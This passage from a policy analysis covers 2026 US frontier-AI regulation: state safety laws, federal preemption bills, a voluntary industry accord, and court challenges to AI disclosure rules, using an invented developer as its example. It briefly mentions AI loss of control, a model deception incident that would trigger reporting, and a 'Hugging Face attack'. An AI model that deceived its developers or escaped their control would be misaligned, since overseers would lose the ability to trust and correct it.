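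An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits, money and persuasion. Persuasion appears to have worked in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Large developers that ran a popular chatbot that minors might use would also have had to publish a child protection plan.

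Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The letter may not have been decisive, because bills fail for many reasons, especially in Utah, where the regular session lasts only about 45 days. Sponsoring the bill did not stop Fiefia from unseating a state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce it.

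Trump seems to have influenced Republican legislators more than Democratic governors, although one failed bill is weak evidence of this. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after his order, and Pritzker signed Illinois's law the following July.

### Voluntary access instead of a duty

The administration still wanted to know what the most capable models could do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing some of them under voluntary agreements. In early June 2026, a little over 16 months after ending a duty to report safety tests, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The order asked some companies to give the government 30 days to examine a model before release (Mitchell, in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).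 Officials could learn more from running their own tests than from reading a company's report, but companies may decline the reviews.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. The six companies that signed it (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised outside audits, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

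The accord may produce results sooner than a statute, because the companies plan to hire their auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. But a voluntary arrangement can lapse without anyone announcing it, whereas Trump had to sign a public revocation to end Biden's reporting duty. A company that loses interest in the accord could let its auditor's contract run out or narrow the audit until it reveals little.

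### How the federal bills treat state laws

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them keep their laws on how people use the models. In return, the federal government would adopt rules based on the three state frontier laws. Large developers would undergo an audit every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Trahan's office said the state laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

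Both the preemption and the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, Illinois could not have required its first audits in 2028. On 1 January 2030 the federal audits would have stopped, and the state laws, blocked but not repealed, would presumably have become enforceable again. Shortly before that date, companies could have lobbied Congress to renew the preemption without the duties.

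An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider rules for a fast-changing technology, but it also discourages people from investing in anything that depends on those rules. An audit firm would hesitate to train specialists for a market that might disappear in three years.

Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Unions and consumer groups opposed the preemption, and the chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to ask courts to strike down state laws.

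Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which limits preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Capitol Releases, the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft.

The safety rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be stricter than SB 53's in several ways. Developers would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable. Officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the very largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed organization. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend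 a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill also has two weaknesses that could matter under a less sympathetic administration. The official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, so the number of covered companies could shrink without a vote in Congress. The preemption also applies to anyone who builds an AI model, not just to companies with federal duties. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the Act, yet a state apparently could not require it to disclose its catastrophic risks. If the federal threshold rose, more companies would be in this position.

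On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

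Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents, and to undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first, and a court could normally review it only later. Anthropic's version protects developers better against a mistaken or political order, but it could be slower in an emergency. It would also override some state laws on the same three subjects. Anthropic supported SB 53 when Congress had passed nothing, so proposing to override state laws now is not necessarily a change of mind.

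| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Replaced by federal rules; states may not regulate how models are developed | Three years, for the preemption and the main federal duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits or incident reporting | None |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | More protective state laws survive | Unknown, because the full text is unpublished |
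| Anthropic's draft, reported November 2026 | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting overridden | Unknown, because the draft is private |

### What would happen to Illinois's audits?

Section 9(b) of the July bill says no state may "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. Larkfield, the invented company with $800 million in revenue, has also spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years, so both the bill's audit duty and Illinois's would apply to it. Illinois would require a yearly audit from 1 January 2028. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Larkfield would have to hire its first auditor under the federal law by 1 March 2028.

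Whether Larkfield would need both audits depends on the meaning of "new". If the word covers any duty beyond those in the federal Act, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement. If it covers only duties that a state adopts after the federal Act, Illinois could still enforce the requirement, because the state has already enacted it. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the first reading, since it says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, and Larkfield could spend years in court over the question.

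The stricter reading might also leave Larkfield with no enforceable duty to publish a safety framework anywhere in the United States for 12 months. Section 9 has no delayed start, so states would lose their power on 1 March 2027, a year before the federal duty to publish a framework would begin.

Under Trahan's November version, the question would be whether Illinois's audit is more protective than the federal one. Illinois's is more protective in one respect, because its auditor must check Larkfield's transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements, while the federal auditor would check only whether the company followed its framework. But the federal audit would cover a company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending, which Illinois's would not.

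| Version of section 9(b) | How a court might read it | Could Illinois enforce its audit? | Could Illinois make it stricter later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | "New" means beyond the federal duties | No | No |
| July | "New" means adopted after the federal Act | Yes | No |
| November | Compare each duty separately | Yes, where it is stricter | Yes |
| November | Compare the two laws as a whole | Only if Illinois's law is more protective overall | Yes, if the whole law then becomes more protective |

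If Illinois lost its audit, the state's attorney general could still opt in to receive the redacted federal audit report and could sue developers that broke the federal law. But the state could not respond if the federal audits proved too weak. That is the main practical difference between the two versions, because even on the more generous reading of the July text, Illinois could keep its current audit but never improve it.

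### One national rule or many?

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, said the United States should not fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

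Most of those bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the three frontier laws are nearly identical. The association's president, Matt Schruers, also argued that conflicting rules hurt smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may well be true of age verification rules, his main example, but the frontier laws exempt smaller companies from their main duties.

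A better argument for a national rule is that a dangerous model can do harm in every state at once, and federal officials can read classified intelligence, hire specialists for the whole country and coordinate with allies. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He said he and his colleagues acted because Congress had not.

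The main arguments for letting states write their own rules are that they can act quickly and try different approaches. Illinois was able to add audits within a year of California's law because nobody had made California's version the national maximum. If audits turn out to be expensive and useless, other states can learn that from Illinois before adopting them. Fiefia said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose preemption has no end date.

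Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, suggested a middle course in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would resolve any direct conflicts. Floor preemption comes close to this. Companies would still face some variation between states, but a state would have little reason to depart from a federal law that already did what it wanted. The scheme works only if the federal floor is high, because a weak one would add federal duties while leaving companies subject to the same differing state laws.

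The July bill would preempt state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports but, as worded, perhaps not direct safety rules. A state might be unable to require more detail in a transparency report but still be free to require a working shutdown procedure. Companies that wanted to avoid prescriptive rules could end up pushing states towards them.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

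Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They also gained six governorships and the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines two issues, so it doesn't show how many people care about safety reports.

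The election's most visible effect so far is on preemption. Trahan announced floor preemption 16 days after the election. But the election may not have been the only cause, because she had been under pressure for months, including from an advertising campaign that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran in her home state in June. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent checks.

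Trump can still veto a bill. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, and at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. None of the three panellists Keith quoted expected a comprehensive law within a year. For now, then, the elections have made Congress less likely to override SB 53 with a weaker law, but they have not made a stronger federal law likely.

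### Which explanations fit?

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik concluded that a reform's survival depends less on how it passes than on whether people later adapt to it and invest in it. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines reorganized their fleets and networks around competition, so returning to the old system would have been expensive. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but many of them came back. Lawmakers had kept the power to grant new ones, and few groups had made investments that depended on a simpler tax code.

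The table compares six cases on five possible explanations for durability. Two of the cases, the toxics inventory and the SEC's climate rule, come from other industries.

| Case | Outcome | Legal form | Organized beneficiaries | Costs already paid | Helpful shock | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting under Executive Order 14110 | Ended in January 2025 | Executive order | None outside government | Small | None | Presidency changed party |
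| SEC climate rule | Abandoned before it took effect | Agency rule | Some investors | Some preparation | None | Presidency changed party |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Weakened in 2006, restored in 2009 | Statute | Residents, researchers and states | Almost 20 years of reports | None recent | Democrats had won Congress and the presidency |
| State AI laws facing the 2025 moratorium | Kept | State statutes | Attorneys general and consumer groups | Varied | None | Republicans held Congress and the presidency |
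| SB 53 | In force so far | State statute | Watchdogs and researchers | Frameworks already written | Hugging Face attack | Democrats throughout in California |
| Utah's HB 286 | Not enacted | Bill | Few with an established stake | None | None before the vote | Republicans throughout |

Differences in legal form match the outcomes well. The order ended in a day and the climate rule never took effect, while the enacted statutes remain. But legislators rarely pass a statute unless it has strong supporters, and those supporters, rather than the legal form, may be what protects it afterwards. A higher level of government can also override a statute (section 9(b)).

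The role of organized beneficiaries is harder to judge. They helped defeat the moratorium, but mostly to protect other AI laws. The people who use SB 53's disclosures are a few watchdogs, researchers and journalists. Illinois's audits may gain stronger defenders, because audit firms will earn money from them. If Patashnik's reasoning is right, a yearly audit requirement should last longer than a requirement to file confidential reports that few people read, but no frontier audit law has existed long enough to test this.

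Companies that have already paid to comply with a disclosure rule may defend its content without caring which government enforces it, so their support could preserve disclosure in general without saving SB 53. Once Larkfield has written a framework for California, it has little to gain from abolishing the requirement, but it still benefits if one federal rule replaces three state ones. The bills fit this pattern, since Obernolte and Trahan kept SB 53's computing threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk while proposing to block the state laws.

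The effect of shocks is easy to overstate. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, but the bill's sponsors had already been revising it for seven weeks. The attack more plausibly influenced later developments, including the accord and California's November recommendations. A shock can also strengthen the case for federal control, and so for preemption.

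Party control explains the federal reversals better than it explains the other cases. The federal government abandoned both the order and the climate rule after the presidency changed parties. But Republican senators voted against the moratorium, Republicans sponsored the Utah and Michigan bills, and Democratic governors vetoed or weakened strict bills in California and New York.

These cases cannot show which explanation is right, because several possible causes usually favor the same outcome. The order had a weak legal form, no outside users, low sunk costs, no helpful shock and a hostile new president, so every explanation predicts that it would end. With so few cases, an explanation can also fit by luck. If five explanations had no predictive value, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of matching each of six cases, there would still be a 44 percent chance that at least one matched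 five or more cases. SB 53 would offer a better test if California elected a government hostile to it, but Democrats have controlled the state since before the law passed.

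## Can the courts strike disclosure rules down?

Courts can block a disclosure law however much political support it has. On 9 November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make large companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change, but it let the state keep requiring companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in California and eight other western states. SB 53 imposes duties that resemble both the climate-risk and the emissions requirements.

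No developer appears to have challenged SB 53, so the best guide is how judges have treated comparable laws. An opponent's two main arguments would be that the law forces companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, and that a single state may not burden commerce across the whole country.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that the outcome of a challenge often depends on which of three tests the judge chooses.

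| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | Purely factual and uncontroversial statements in commercial speech | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

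Most disclosure laws pass the lenient Zauderer test, but very few laws survive strict scrutiny. The Zauderer test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little to lose by stating a plain fact about his own terms.

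Judges disagree about how far to extend this leniency. Some have applied Zauderer to warnings about cigarettes and to labels showing where meat comes from, while others would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. Courts have since treated scientific disputes as controversial too, such as whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Nor have courts settled what counts as commercial speech. An advertisement clearly does, but a safety report that no customer asked for might not.

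### Facts, labels and opinions

The conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, shows how much the wording of a disclosure can matter. The Dodd-Frank Act required manufacturers to investigate whether their tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the SEC's rule, some companies had to state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement by two votes to one. The majority thought Zauderer covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also held that the statement carried a moral judgement a company might reject, and that the government had not shown it would reduce the fighting. Companies still had to investigate their supplies and file reports.

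In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content listed in the law, including hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeal judges instead applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports, because companies had to take positions on politically charged subjects in terms the state had chosen. The judges suggested that California could still require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

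States have successfully defended laws that require companies to report business facts. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases to a state agency, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The court treated the required reports as commercial speech and held that the law passed intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to decide whether *Zauderer* applied. One judge dissented in part because he thought a company's pricing strategy was not commercial speech.

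The climate ruling of November 2026 is the closest precedent for SB 53. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because the figures were factual, came from its own operations and mattered to investors. The duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails strict scrutiny because those emissions were too remote from the company's business. The duty to report on climate risk probably fails it too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

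The vote was two to one, and the ruling was preliminary. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, who had also sat in *X Corp.*, would have blocked the emissions reports as well. He argued that a statement does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*). If the Supreme Court adopted his argument, much of SB 53 would be harder to defend.

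### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first major court test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include the datasets' sources and approximate size, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect and later asked the court to suspend enforcement during the case.

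xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional on its face under the Due Process Clause. Its claims about speech and about the taking of trade secrets without compensation were narrower, because they challenged the law only as applied to xAI. If xAI won only on those, other developers might still have to comply.

In March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they could help people compare AI models on the market. He was inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the case was so different from Zauderer, which concerned a misleading advertisement. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, 2026) but had not shown that it was likely to win.

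xAI's evidence was thin. Bernal criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. The company had not shown that its own datasets differed from competitors' in a way that made them trade secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing (Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*). xAI could return with better evidence. It also has a respectable complaint about retroactivity, since AB 2013 covers systems that companies released before the law existed.

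xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their decisions. As of 28 November the court had not published one, Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

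A win for California would only partly help defend SB 53. The data a company used to train a model is a matter of record, but SB 53 also covers predictions about how the model might behave.

### Which parts of SB 53 are exposed?

The requirement to publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most vulnerable to a court challenge. If Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, reports how many volunteers completed its biology task with and without the model, it is stating facts about a past test. If it must also publish its view of whether the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths, it has to predict how attackers will behave and how well its safeguards will work. Experts disagree about these risks, so a judge could consider the subject controversial, and the summary clearly resembles the climate-risk reports.

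California has good replies. SB 53 makes Larkfield summarize assessments done under its own framework, rather than answer a list of questions about its strategy. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger public interest than informing investors. But under strict scrutiny, the state must show that less restrictive means would not work. In the climate case, the judges thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports. Larkfield could point out that leading AI developers published risk assessments before any law required them. The state could answer by citing Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing one for Grok 4.

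The duty to describe one's own safety procedures is easier to defend in court. How Larkfield tests its models and guards their weights are facts about its operations that a business customer might well consider when choosing a supplier. The judges in *X Corp.* were willing to let a state require companies to disclose their existing policies. The Act's vagueness weakens enforcement but helps its defense here, because Larkfield sets its own danger thresholds and need not endorse anyone else's. Larkfield could still object to organizing its account around "catastrophic risk", a category that legislators defined and that it might think fanciful. A judge who agreed could block some of the ten required subjects and leave the rest.

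Confidential incident reports are probably the least likely of the three to be struck down. Larkfield must give the date of an incident and a plain account of what happened. Governments routinely demand such facts, for example after workplace accidents. The company also does not have to tell its customers anything.

Confidential reports can still raise First Amendment problems, however. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept a block on a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children, a ruling recounted in the Northern District of California's *Netchoice v. AG California* (2025). The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment can apply even though the assessments were for officials rather than the public. Confidentiality may even weaken the state's argument that disclosure informs purchases, because buyers and investors cannot read the reports.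 The incident reports are therefore safe mainly because they are factual. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are equally confidential but contain more opinion, so they are more exposed to challenge. Incident reports also require some judgement, since Larkfield must explain why the event qualifies. In a deception case, that may mean stating that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

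### Can one state regulate a national industry?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. The law mainly affected farmers in other states, because almost all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge, holding that large effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law invalid. A law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses will still almost always fail. If a law treats everyone alike, challengers must show that it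 substantially burdens interstate commerce and that this burden clearly exceeds the local benefits. The justices disagreed about how to make that comparison, and some doubted that judges could weigh economic costs against moral benefits at all.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that *Ross* does not protect state rules on training frontier models. In the *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) to a House subcommittee, he wrote that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from one trained to meet another's. Because a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each of the 50 states, he argues, the strictest state would in effect decide what everyone in the country can use. He also considers frontier development a national security matter and therefore a federal responsibility.

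This argument would be strong against conflicting rules on training. If one state required developers to remove certain biology papers from their training data and another forbade it, no single model could comply with both. SB 53 imposes no such requirement. Larkfield can publish one framework for the whole country and train its model as it likes, provided it keeps its own promises. The law also treats local and outside companies alike, and several of the largest developers are based in California, so it is hardly designed to protect local firms from outsiders. Frazier accepts that states may "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts", though he would leave frontier development to Congress.

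Opponents could instead challenge the cost of complying with several states' laws. That cost would grow if each state required its own audit or incident format. But the three existing laws are so similar that a court would probably find the extra burden small. Business groups made a comparable claim against California's climate-disclosure laws. A trial judge dismissed it, and the groups chose not to revise it, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The dismissal is only a modest precedent because, for the emissions law, the judge ruled on jurisdiction rather than on the merits. In the Oregon drug-price case, the trial judge declined to rule for either side on interstate commerce before the appeal.

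### What has the Justice Department filed?

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force does not appear to have filed anything in court against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The department created the task force on 9 January 2026 to carry out an order Trump had issued the previous month. The task force's founding memo listed interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules among the possible grounds for a challenge, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

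The department has taken part in other AI cases. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). That law has little to do with disclosure. In November the department announced another AI task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement, Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

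The department has not explained why it has not challenged the frontier laws, but a suit would be difficult. Congress has passed no statute that clearly overrides them, *Ross* weakens the commerce argument, and a developer would be a more natural plaintiff for the speech argument because the speech is the developer's. The largest developers have had little reason to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI now wants it strengthened, and suing to avoid describing its safety work would bring a company bad publicity. That could change if a state tried to impose a large penalty.

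### What careful drafting can protect

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to connect disclosures to a company's products and how it develops them, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. Following this advice, legislators would replace SB 53's broad summary of risk assessments with a list of specific facts, such as which tests Larkfield ran, on which version of the model, with how many attempts and what results, and which of its own thresholds the model crossed. Requiring these facts would be safer in court and more useful to readers than requiring a paragraph that concludes the risk is acceptable. Legislators could therefore require much more specific frameworks without making the requirements more vulnerable to legal challenge, as long as the details are factual.

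Protection for trade secrets also helps a disclosure law survive in court. Oregon's law lets companies mark information as a trade secret, and the state may publish it only if the public interest requires it. By December 2023 drug makers had made more than 10,500 such claims, according to the trade association that sued. The state had never published any of the information, and the association failed to persuade the court that the law took its members' property. SB 53 goes further by letting developers make their own redactions. However, developers may use such an exception heavily, as drug makers did in Oregon.

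States should also collect evidence that their laws work. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on studies that linked mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions to reductions of about 7 to 8 percent. California had no such evidence for reporting emissions by suppliers and customers, and it lost on that requirement. Nobody has comparable figures for SB 53. California could defend parts of SB 53 as a way to inform buyers and investors, but it would be harder to prove that disclosure prevents catastrophes.

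Legislators can easily add a clause that lets the rest of a law survive if a court strikes down one part, but it offers only partial protection. California's emissions law has such a clause, and the Ninth Circuit still sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether the valid reporting duties could stand alone.

A rule that forces a company to publish an opinion it does not hold could be struck down under the First Amendment, however carefully it is drafted. The amendment does not restrict what California itself says, so state officials could instead collect Larkfield's test results and publish their own assessment of the danger. They would need staff capable of making that assessment.
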